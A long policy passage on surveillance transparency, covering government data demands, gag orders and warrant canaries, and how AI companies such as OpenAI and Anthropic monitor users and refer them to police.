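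The number of orders and the number of phone numbers and addresses collected can move in opposite directions. Suppose the FISA court lets the FBI collect records about one man with email accounts at three companies, and each company hands over ten addresses that he has been in touch with. ODNI would count one order, one target and 33 addresses, including his own three. In 2024, eight orders for business records produced 63,260 phone numbers and addresses. In 2025, three orders with three targets produced 268,369. Someone who followed only the number of orders would think that the FBI was using the power less. All three of the 2025 orders relied on the exception that survived Section 215's lapse.

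A large increase can also have an ordinary explanation. The NSA normally hides Americans' names in its reports, but other agencies can ask to see them. It revealed 24,487 identities in this way in 2025, up from 12,873 the year before. ODNI attributes the rise to a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure, though someone who saw only the totals might suspect that officials were taking an interest in their rivals. Outsiders have to take ODNI's explanation on trust, and ODNI says it often can't disclose the reasons for a change.

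ODNI also counts how often the government told people in criminal cases that it meant to use FISA evidence against them. The government did so in six proceedings in 2025. None of the notices from 2023 to 2025 involved Section 702, although that programme has hundreds of thousands of targets. Most of the targets will never face an American court, but Americans whose messages are in the database can't expect to find out from these notices either.

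Each company report covers one firm. Google began publishing its report in 2010. Every six months, it reports how many requests for user data it received from each country, how many accounts they covered, and how often it handed over any data. For the United States, it separates ordinary subpoenas from search warrants and other court orders. It reports national security demands separately, and only in broad ranges.

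### The number bands

The ranges apply to orders under FISA and to national security letters. The FBI issues these letters without a judge's approval to obtain records such as a customer's name and the numbers they called, but it can't use them to read messages. It sent between 8,865 and 11,158 letters a year from 2023 to 2025, containing between 29,203 and 37,267 requests. A letter that asks about three email addresses counts as three requests, and the FBI often sends several letters about one person, so the number of people is much smaller than the number of requests.

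The FBI can forbid the recipient of a national security letter from revealing it if a senior official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2008 that 97 per cent of the letters in a sample carried a gag order. Companies that receive FISA orders must also keep them secret.

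Until 2014 the government treated even the total number of demands on a company as classified. After the Snowden leaks it allowed companies to publish approximate totals, and in 2015 Congress put a wider set of options into law. The U.S. Code's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* (2019) lists the formats companies can use. The last column below shows what a company would publish if every six months it received one FISA order for the content of messages, three FISA orders for other records and no national security letters.

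| Period | Width of band | What the company can separate | What it would publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1,000 | Letters, content orders and other orders, with some further detail | 0–999 for each |
| Six months | 500 | Letters, content orders and other orders | 0–499 for each |
| Six months | 250 | Nothing | 0–249 in total |
| A year | 100 | Nothing | 0–99 in total |

The lowest reporting band always starts at zero, so a company that reports in bands can't tell its customers that it received no national security letters. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) points out that 20 letters and 498 letters look the same.

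Suppose an email service receives three letters in the first half of an election year and 480 in the second half, nearly all about people who work for one party. If it reported in bands of 500, it would publish "0–499" both times, hiding a 160-fold increase. With 20 more letters in the second half, the band would change to 500–999, and customers would see that the number had risen, but not by how much or whom the letters were about.

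The company can also publish a band for the number of accounts or other selectors, which often reveals more. If the 480 letters named 1,500 accounts, the company would report 0–499 letters but 1,500–1,999 accounts. When Google first published such figures, for the first half of 2013, it reported 0–999 FISA orders for content but 9,000–9,999 accounts. A band of 500 or 1,000 hides little about the overall scale at a company of Google's size, but it may hide it entirely at a small service.

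Companies must also wait at least six months before publishing FISA figures in bands of 500 or 1,000, and about 18 months if the orders concern a new product. Figures covering orders from the months before a November election would therefore appear the following summer at the earliest.

### Challenging the gags

Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a national security letter in 2004 and sued under the name John Doe. When the Second Circuit decided *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* in 2008, the law required judges to treat a senior official's certificate about national security as conclusive unless the official had acted in bad faith. The court rejected that rule and held that the government must show a good reason to expect harm, and that a bare assurance from the FBI director was not enough.

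They also made the government, instead of the recipient, responsible for going to court. A recipient who objected to the gag would only have to tell the government, perhaps within ten days. The government would then have about 30 days to ask a judge to keep the gag in place, and the judge would have perhaps 60 days to decide. The court thought the government could manage this easily, since perhaps no more than three recipients had ever challenged a gag. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to NYCLU's *Obama Administration Will Not Ask Supreme Court To Take Up National Security*.

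In 2015 Congress put a similar procedure into law. Besides changing the rules on gags and company reports, it banned the use of national security letters for bulk collection, but it did not adopt a presidential review group's recommendation that judges approve the letters before the FBI sent them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*. Merrill couldn't reveal that he was John Doe until 2010, and he couldn't describe everything the FBI had asked for, which included a customer's complete web browsing history, until late 2015.

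The mobile phone company CREDO and the internet company Cloudflare brought the next major challenge. A trial judge had found the gags unconstitutional in 2013 but accepted them after the 2015 changes. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2017 and slightly amended its opinion in *In re National Security Letter* (2022). It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech, and upheld the gags because an official has to assess each recipient individually, the law lists the possible harms, and the government has to prove its case if the recipient objects. According to EFF, the Justice Department partly lifted the gags on both companies days before the 2017 hearing, which allowed them to identify themselves.

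In April 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including any zeros, or else ranges of 25 or 100 starting at one. The FBI refused, but said Twitter could tell users that the demands affected only "an infinitesimally small percentage" of them, and Twitter sued.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld the FBI's refusal to let Twitter publish exact figures on the national security demands it had received. The judges accepted that such figures would help hostile states and terrorists work out which services the government was watching and which were safe. They also accepted that if Twitter could publish its figures, other companies would do the same, and the combined figures would reveal more. The government explained the danger to the judges in secret statements.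 It refused to show these to Twitter's lawyer, who had passed a background check, because he had no "need to know". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

The government's argument for secrecy is stronger, especially for catastrophe monitoring, than EFF suggested when it called the ruling a new low in judicial deference to claims of national security. A plotter choosing between two small messaging services would like to know that one of them had never received a demand. But the argument gets weaker as the figures age, and Twitter's were more than nine years old by the time of the ruling. The trial judge found that publishing even old figures could do serious harm, but she relied on evidence that nobody outside the government can examine. Congress could let companies publish exact numbers after, say, five years, which would keep current coverage secret and let historians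 and voters find a surge in demands before everyone responsible had left office.

### Secret orders in ordinary criminal cases

Most gag orders don't involve intelligence agencies. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, prosecutors who demand customer data can ask a judge to forbid the company from telling the customer. The judge must find reason to believe that telling the customer would, for example, endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously jeopardise the investigation. The act sets no limit on how long the order can last.

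Microsoft sued over secrecy orders in 2016. It said it had received 5,624 federal demands in 18 months, of which 2,576 came with secrecy orders, and that 1,752 of those orders had no end date. In October 2017 the Justice Department told prosecutors that they should normally ask for orders lasting a year or less, and Microsoft dropped the case. In 2021 a Microsoft executive told Congress that the company still received seven to ten secrecy orders a day.

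These gags have covered investigations of politicians from both parties. In February 2018, during Trump's first term, prosecutors looking for the source of leaks ordered Apple to hand over records that turned out to include those of Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell, two Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee. Apple could not tell them until 2021. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that prosecutors in such cases had obtained records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional staff, and had not told judges that the records involved Congress when they asked for secrecy.

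In the newer dispute, senators released an FBI document in October 2025 showing that investigators had obtained phone records of eight Republican senators and one Republican congressman. The records covered four days around the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and gave the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what anyone said. Special Counsel Jack Smith had been investigating Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election, in a case that began under the FBI code name Arctic Frost. Smith's lawyers said the subpoenas were lawful and the records were relevant because Trump and his associates had phoned senators on 6 January. A federal judge had ordered phone companies to keep the demands secret for a year. The federal courts' administrative office said that prosecutors in Washington usually identify only a phone number or account when they request such orders, so a judge would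 probably not know that it belonged to a senator.

Whether or not the investigations were justified, in both of them officials of one administration examined the records of politicians from the other party, and the procedure for approving secrecy gave the judge no way to notice. Requiring prosecutors to tell the judge when an account belongs to a politician or a journalist would fix this with little extra work.

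Congress first responded in November 2025 by letting senators sue for at least $500,000 if the government obtained their data without notifying them. A week later, the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal that provision. A broader bill, the NDO Fairness Act, would apply to everyone, requiring judges to give written reasons for secrecy orders and limiting how long the orders could last. Arcand (2026) discusses it for the conservative site Townhall in *An 'Arctic Frost'-Style Investigation Could Be Prevented With This Bill*, but the title overstates the bill's effect. Prosecutors could still issue the same subpoenas, though they would find it harder to keep them secret.

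The House passed the NDO Fairness Act on 31 August 2026. Its Republican sponsor, Scott Fitzgerald, called the vote unanimous in a press release published by Urban Milwaukee, *Rep. Fitzgerald’s NDO Fairness Act Passes House of Representatives*. According to Bublé (2026), in *House Passes Bill To Curb Secret Prosecutor Orders*, it was a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. No Senate vote had been reported by early December. The House passed a similar bill in 2022, but the Senate never voted on it.

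In July 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington limited gag orders by ruling against blanket ones, which let prosecutors impose secrecy on later subpoenas that no judge had considered.

Some companies keep quiet about government demands even without a gag order. In September 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Pramila Jayapal, both Democrats, complained that federal agencies routinely ask companies to stay silent when the agencies have no power to require it. Common Dreams' *Jayapal and Wyden Demand Probe of 'Unlimited Surveillance' and Subpoena Abuses* reports that in July 2025 the immigration agency ICE sent Harvard three subpoenas about foreign students and asked it not to disclose them. The Department of Homeland Security issued a press release about the subpoenas the next day.

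In a more serious case, ICE's investigative branch used a power meant for customs matters to secretly obtain six months of phone records for Georgia Fort, a Minneapolis journalist whom officers had arrested after she covered a protest. Wyden and Jayapal said the Justice Department had made similar requests for silence for over four decades, so the practice long predates the present administration. A bipartisan bill introduced in May 2026 would restrict federal subpoenas for phone and internet records (Bublé, 2026, *Bipartisan Bill Would Rein In Gov't Subpoena Use*), but companies can already ignore a request that has no legal force.

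### Apple and the British notice

In Britain a minister can require a company to maintain the technical ability to hand over data, if a judicial commissioner approves. The company may not reveal that it has received such a notice. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of users in other countries. Apple offers an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, that prevents it from reading a customer's backups. Two weeks after the report, Apple stopped offering this setting to new users in Britain and said that existing users would have to turn it off, but it did not say that it had received a notice.

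Apple also took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which held a hearing behind closed doors in March. News organisations, civil liberties groups and members of the US Congress asked for openness. The Home Office wanted to keep secret even the existence of the case, along with the names of the parties, but the tribunal refused in April. It said that holding such a hearing without telling the public would have been a "truly extraordinary step", and that publishing the bare details would not damage national security.

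The public learned from the ruling only that Apple had brought a claim against the home secretary about her powers to issue such notices. The tribunal did not confirm what the notice said, or that the press reports were accurate. In August 2025 the American director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice, limited to British users.

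A transparency report would not have revealed any of this, because Apple counts demands for customers' data, not orders to provide a capability. The public learned about the notice from a leak, and then from Apple's withdrawal of a feature. If Apple had complied quietly, its British customers would still be using that feature, even though it no longer protected them from the government.

### Warrant canaries

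A warrant canary is a statement, such as "we have never received a national security letter," that a company repeats regularly and drops when a letter arrives. Although the company can't disclose a secret demand, it can say that it hasn't received one for as long as that is true. After the USA PATRIOT Act, librarians put up signs saying that the FBI had not been there and advising visitors to watch for the signs' removal.

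The legal theory behind warrant canaries is that the state can sometimes forbid people to speak but can hardly ever force them to lie. The Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that schools could not make children salute the flag, and in 1977 that New Hampshire could not punish a motorist for covering the state motto on his number plate. By the same reasoning, the government presumably can't make a company publish a false statement about surveillance.

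The government could reply that it isn't asking for a new statement, and that a company that sets up a signal to reveal secret demands breaks the gag when it uses the signal. No American court is known to have decided the question. The Ninth Circuit's ruling against Twitter helps the government a little, because it accepted that a report of zero demands can be sensitive information. But the 2015 law on reporting in bands covers only companies already under a duty of secrecy. A company that has never received a demand can say so, but it has to stop when the first one arrives.

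The known cases show how hard it is to interpret silence:

- Apple wrote in its first transparency report, in November 2013, that it had never received an order under Section 215. Journalists noticed in September 2014 that later reports had left the sentence out. Apple might have received an order, but in January 2014 the government had also changed the rules on what companies could publish, and its lawyers might have removed the sentence for that reason.
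- Reddit, the discussion site, dropped a similar statement from the report it published in March 2016. When users asked about it, the chief executive, Steve Huffman, said he had been advised not to comment either way.
- Riseup, a collective in Seattle that provides email to political activists, failed to renew its canary in late 2016. Many users feared a broad attack on activists. In February 2017 Riseup revealed that it had received two sealed warrants, one about a ring that extorted money by disabling websites and the other about ransomware.

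When Riseup's warrant canary lapsed, its users had good reason to suspect political surveillance, but they were apparently wrong. The canary covered so many kinds of demand that an ordinary extortion case made it lapse. Riseup then wrote a narrower one.

EFF and several partners started Canary Watch in early 2015 to track warrant canaries on one website. The partners included the Calyx Institute, which Merrill had founded. The list grew from 11 companies to nearly 70 before the organisers closed the site in May 2016. Companies had changed the wording or location of their canaries, or published them late, and it was often impossible to tell whether a change meant anything.

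Suppose, for illustration, that 100 small companies publish canaries and five of them receive a secret demand during the year. Four of the five remove their canaries, and one is too afraid to. Ten of the other 95 let theirs lapse because somebody forgot, redesigned the website or took cautious legal advice. Of the 14 canaries that disappear, only four reflect a real demand, so a missing canary raises the chance that a company received one from 5 per cent to 29 per cent. That might be enough to make a dissident change her email provider, but it wouldn't show that the government had done anything wrong.

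A warrant canary also works only once, because after a company receives its first demand, it can no longer truthfully say that it has received none. Large companies receive that first demand early, so users would see no change if a new one arrived in an election year, whether it targeted a terrorist or a candidate.

Legislators can also ban canaries. Since 2015, Australian law has required the police to get a special warrant to search stored phone and internet records for a journalist's source. Disclosing that such a warrant does or does not exist is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A publisher that posted "we know of no warrant against our reporters" could be breaking the law even if the statement were true. A 2018 law on help with encrypted messages allows Australian companies to publish only the total number of requests they receive over a period of at least six months.

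### Does publication change behaviour?

Transparency reports have not done much to hold down surveillance. ODNI reported 89,138 Section 702 targets for 2013 in its first report, and the number has nearly quadrupled since, with a new report every year. Requests for delayed-notice search warrants also rose steeply while the courts published annual counts. Surveillance might have grown faster without the reports, but the published figures can't show whether it would have.

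Figures seem to have more effect when somebody uses them in a dispute. Microsoft's count of gag orders with no end date was central to its lawsuit, and the Justice Department changed its policy while the case was pending. The FBI's searches for information about Americans fell after years of publicity, but also after new software and new legal limits, so nobody can say how much of the fall publicity caused.

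Transparency reports can show whether another reform worked. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that police generally need legal authority, such as a warrant, to obtain the name behind an internet address. The phone company Rogers reported about 175,000 government requests for 2013 and about 114,000 for 2014. The ruling probably caused the drop, which the public could not have seen without the company's reports.

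Publicity about surveillance can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by nearly 30 per cent after the Snowden leaks in June 2013. The study compares traffic before and after a single event, so something else may account for part of the fall. If the effect is real, the harm comes more from the surveillance than from the reporting, since without the reporting people would read freely only because they didn't know who was watching.

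### What the counts leave out

Published totals include only what someone has decided to count, so the FBI's query figures left out its filter searches. The totals also cover only government demands, so they leave out information that companies volunteer, such as AI companies' referrals of users to the police.

Agencies can also buy data. Companies collect phone locations and browsing records from apps and websites and sell them through brokers, and the government's view is that agencies need no warrant or subpoena to buy them. In January 2024 Wyden published a letter in which the NSA confirmed that it buys records of Americans' internet traffic. Buying a record of someone's movements affects her much as subpoenaing it would, but the purchase leaves no demand for the original company to report, and ODNI's statistics have no section for it.

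Companies also can't report surveillance that bypasses them. An agency that taps a cable or infects a phone with Pegasus doesn't send the company a request. In 2014, Vodafone published a report on government demands in the 29 countries where it operated. It said that in a small number of them, the law required the authorities to have direct access to its network. Officials there could listen without telling Vodafone, so it had no demands to count.

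## What safeguards govern the monitoring of AI users?

AI companies monitor for misuse on their own initiative. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both scan conversations automatically, close accounts and reserve the right to pass what they find to the police. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and notes that most of the industry's risk management is still voluntary. Most safeguards for users are therefore company promises.

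### From classifier to police

The companies' monitoring has roughly the same stages as Bostrom's Panopticon, in which everybody wears a recording "freedom tag".

Bostrom's hypothetical tag would record everything its wearer does. A chatbot company records only what users type, upload or ask the software to do. Anyone, including a plotter, can avoid that by running an open-weight model on a private computer, so company monitoring could not handle Bostrom's worst case. Companies are recording more, though. Under the privacy policy that Anthropic adopted in July 2026, whatever Claude retrieves from a connected service, such as a user's files, becomes part of the data the company holds.

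In the Panopticon, AI classifies people's movements and flags suspicious ones. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company uses classifiers, blocklists, AI models that reason about a case, and software that recognises known files. It also looks for patterns across several conversations, because one message may seem harmless alone. The problem of detecting rare events arises here too. If such a system wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of 700 million people, it would wrongly flag 700,000.

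Trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context, like the "freedom officers" who watch flagged feeds in Bostrom's system. OpenAI says it limits the staff's access to user information, but it does not promise to hide names until they are needed for an investigation, as Bostrom's system could.

The usual penalty is a ban. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude is not available, so attempts at mass harm probably account for very few. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, or about 11 per cent, up from about 3 per cent. Most banned users never appeal, so the overall share of mistaken bans is unknown.

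Bostrom's officers can send a police unit or a drone. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target or a time. In 2025 it said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Anthropic's policy is worded more broadly. ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new texts shows that the old one already allowed disclosure to protect anyone's health or safety. The new one also names serious harm to property and "other illegal activity", provided that Anthropic believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary. Governments decide what is illegal, so that wording would cover an unlicensed march as well as a bomb plot.

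On identity, the companies are moving in the opposite direction from Bostrom. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company sometimes requires a government identity document and allows no exceptions. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for certain capabilities, run by a contractor, Persona, which can include a scan of the user's face. Such checks make sense for preventing catastrophes, because a company could answer questions from a known virologist that it would refuse to answer for a stranger. But they also attach a legal name, and sometimes a face, to a record of private conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that a security incident exposed about 2,500 Persona files on a system authorised for US government use, although it is unclear how sensitive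 they were. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is.

Finally, the companies store some of what they find. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it. If the software has flagged the chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep it for two years and the safety score for seven. Anthropic could therefore hold a classifier's rating of someone as dangerous for up to five years after deleting the conversation needed to check it.

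### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for violating the company's rules, and staff reviewed it. They closed the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, later wrote to a Canadian minister that this was because they had not found "credible and imminent planning". On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then killed herself.

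When the killer's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. It gave that account to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible some months earlier, and that under them it would refer the first account if it were discovered today. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. Nobody can know whether alerting them in June would have prevented the attack eight months later.

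*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma 2026) counts 38 lawsuits in one California federal court over the killings. Families filed seven in April and thirty on 2 September, and British Columbia and a school board filed one on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders declined. No court has tested any of the claims in these lawsuits. The province plans to amend its complaint when it gets the chat logs, and OpenAI wants to argue the case in British Columbia. Sharma, a consultant, used Anthropic's Claude for his research and discloses that Anthropic competes with OpenAI.

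The provincial privacy regulator has also had trouble getting information from OpenAI. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), it asked in February for the company's policies and details of the killer's interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not comply, so the regulator opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could influence behaviour, and does not directly address whether the company should have called the police.

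On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests and no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI said the referrals were disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. They held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation. The other report was about cyberstalking in Florida. Both cases may have justified calling the police, but neither involved mass killing, so a system that also looks for mass attacks is already used against ordinary crime.

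OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the share that turned out to be mistaken.

### Should companies have a legal duty to warn?

In 2025, users were angry to learn that OpenAI might report them, and Futurism noted that Altman had recently called for conversations with ChatGPT to be as private as those with a doctor or lawyer. Within a year, after Tumbler Ridge, people were angry that OpenAI had not reported someone.

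British Columbia's main claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist told the campus police, who released the man. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. No court has applied this duty to an AI company.

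The case for giving AI companies a duty similar to therapists' is that the company may be the only one who knows about the threat. Therapists depend on confidentiality at least as much as chatbots do, and they have worked under their duty for fifty years. Without a law, a private company sets its own threshold for calling the police and can change it whenever it likes.

TechCentral.ie reports several objections. Bryan Choi, a law professor, says that under current law a chatbot does not have the "special relationship" with its user that a therapist has with a patient. Chinmayi Sharma, of Fordham University, points out that therapists, unlike AI companies, are trained and licensed to assess threats, and she worries that biased software would flag minority groups more often. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist or a pathogen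 researcher from someone planning a crime. He thinks a credible threat shows up only in patterns across many sessions, but finding them would mean examining everybody's conversations more closely. Some people would stop using chatbots for personal problems.

A duty to warn could also change how the US Constitution applies to monitoring. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company that scans its own service needs no warrant. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules had required or encouraged them. If Congress made AI companies scan their users, defendants could argue that those scans were government searches too. According to TechCentral.ie, the civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes argues that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional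 rights.

Congress could avoid the problem by requiring companies to report only the threats they already know about, but then a company that never looked would have nothing to report. Punishing companies for failing to report, but never for mistaken reports, would also push them to report too much, and each extra report puts a private conversation into police files without a judge's approval. If legislators want a reporting duty, a narrow one seems best. It could cover serious threats of violence, protect companies that make reasonable decisions about whether to report, and require the police to delete reports that prove unfounded.

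### Government demands for chats

Governments can also ask for data themselves. OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving American police the content of chats, and a subpoena or other legal order for details such as a name or payment record. It makes an exception if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. Both companies promise to tell users about a government demand unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency.

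| Demands that OpenAI received | For content | For other records | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

The first row comes from OpenAI's report for that period and the last from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Demands for content rose about elevenfold in 18 months, no doubt partly because more people were using ChatGPT. In the second half of 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 demands for content but only one of the ten emergency requests, so the emergency exception was not an easy way for police to get data without a warrant.

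Anthropic received far fewer, reporting none for the first half of 2025 and 22 for the second half, two of which were for content.

American law lets companies report national security demands only in wide ranges. OpenAI reported 0–249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 0–99 for all of 2024.

The companies' own referrals may now matter more than these demands. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in three months, after receiving 146 demands for content in the preceding six months. A referral may contain less than a warrant would produce, but no judge has to approve it, and OpenAI's promise to notify users covers only government demands.

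### Anthropic and the Defense Department

AI companies also sell their models to governments, which could use them to search data that agencies already hold. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026 (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*), and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

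The department could fairly argue that Congress and the courts, not a supplier, should decide what surveillance is allowed. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups answered part of this argument in a brief supporting Anthropic, according to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026). They told the judge that privacy law is decades behind the technology, and that agencies "lawfully" collect Americans' data in bulk, partly by buying it. A promise to stay within the law therefore rules out less than it appears to. An AI model might be able to read all the location records that agencies can buy, which analysts could never do.

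A contract limit like Anthropic's can slow capture, and a public dispute over such a limit alerts voters. But the limit binds only one supplier's model, and the department can buy from a competitor that sets fewer restrictions.

### Monitoring chips instead of users

Some researchers propose monitoring the computers that train powerful AI models, a process that takes thousands of specialised chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) reports that high-end chips for AI data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. Monitoring them would affect a few large companies but not ordinary people's laptops, and this narrow scope is the first protection against abuse.

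The second protection is to report a few facts and keep the rest secret, which is a form of structured transparency. A meter inside the chip could count calculations and sign the total with a built-in key. An inspector could then check whether a training run had passed a legal threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 American executive order (since revoked), without seeing the data or the code. An inspector could also check a chip's location without learning anything about its work. In one common design, a server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This may show that nobody has smuggled it to another continent.

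O'Gara and colleagues also discuss chips that run only with a valid licence. The chip can check the licence offline, so it does not need to report anything, but whoever issues licences could shut down a rival's computers by refusing to renew them. Splitting the signing key among several institutions under a threshold scheme would reduce that risk.

These safeguards are still mostly proposals. O'Gara and colleagues warn that carelessly designed chip monitoring could increase government surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. They want rules on who may see the information and act on it, and they list privacy among the unsolved problems. Chip monitoring would do little to stop someone from misusing a finished model, so it could not replace monitoring users.

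### Which safeguards exist?

The table shows how the safeguards from earlier sections apply to the monitoring of users. The legal duties are mainly European, and some cover only part of each service.

| Safeguard | Required by law | Promised by the companies | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant | Generally, when American police demand the content of chats | OpenAI insists on one for content | For scanning, for reading by staff, and for referrals |
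| Outside inspector | Privacy regulators in Europe and Canada can investigate | None | Routine inspection of flagged chats and referrals |
| Divided control | None | Only some staff can see user data | Any key holder outside the company |
| Limits on what staff see | EU law allows only the data that a stated purpose needs | OpenAI limits reviewers' access | Outside control over what the classifiers look for |
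| Expiry | EU law bans keeping personal data longer than necessary | Anthropic sets limits of 30 days, two years and seven years | An end date for the monitoring itself |
| Publication | The EU requires reports on moderation | Counts of government demands, and OpenAI's planned safety reports | A breakdown of referrals |
| Right to complain | EU users can complain to a privacy regulator | Appeals against bans | Notice of a referral, or an appeal against it |

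The EU's Digital Services Act prompted OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic's report covers only certain features of Claude.

Companies' promises are easier to change than laws. Anthropic's new privacy policy, published on 8 June 2026, took effect 30 days later. Public criticism can improve a promise just as quickly. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to criticism in June by agreeing to tell users when it rejects or downgrades their requests on national security grounds. Without such notice, users would not know they had a reason to complain.

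Referral to the police most needs an outside check and is also the easiest stage at which to add one. OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter average just over two a day, so an independent reviewer could read each conversation, with the name removed, before the company identified anyone. TechCentral.ie mentions proposals for such independent bodies. Urgent cases could go to the police at once and to the reviewer within 48 hours, as with emergency wiretaps. The reviewer would also need to sample cases the company decided not to refer, since the Tumbler Ridge account was one of them.

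## Would the safeguards survive a government determined to remove them?

A government can rewrite a monitoring system's rules much faster than anyone can dismantle the system. Julian Sanchez, a research fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, based an objection on this in 2013, which Bostrom quotes when he concedes that a surveillance system on standby could make oppression more likely. Sanchez imagines a state that installs cameras in every home, can switch them on only with a warrant, and scrupulously obeys that rule for many years. The cameras would be difficult to remove and "too potent a tool of control" if they ever fell into the wrong hands.

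Sanchez was replying to two fellow libertarians, Roger Pilon and Richard Epstein, who had defended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and said that critics could not cite a single abuse in 12 years. He disputed that, but he mainly argued that a clean record does not settle the question, because the danger lies in who controls the system next. He thought that even someone who was not a tyrant could abuse it out of panic or too much confidence in their own judgement of the public good.

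In a democracy, a monitoring system will pass from one government to another. Eight presidents have held office since Congress passed FISA in 1978. If each of eight governments had an independent 5 per cent chance of trying to capture a system, the chance that at least one would try would be about 34 per cent.

Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution answered Sanchez a year later in a Cato Unbound debate. In *Legal Safeguards, Not Disarmament* (2014), he argues that there is no one right answer, and that voters may reasonably accept more risk that the NSA is reading their messages in return for less risk that it misses something important. His position depends on later voters being able to reverse that choice, and Sanchez doubts they could once the cameras are in place.

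### When officials disobey

Courts have no police force of their own. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal judges' orders work for the Justice Department, so enforcing an order against the president depends on his own subordinates. In March 2016 the Polish government refused to print a judgment of the Constitutional Tribunal in the official journal, where judgments must be published to take effect. In 2025 the White House dismissed inspectors general without the legally required notice, and no judge reinstated them.

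A government can disobey the law more easily when a programme is secret, as the United States found after the September 11 attacks. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept international communications of suspected al-Qaeda members without the court orders that FISA required, even when one end was in the United States. A Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches for national security. The White House decided which lawyers could know about the programme, and it did not tell Yoo's own superior. Of the FISA court's judges, only the presiding judge knew. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed some members of Congress, and recalled that none of them suggested stopping the programme.

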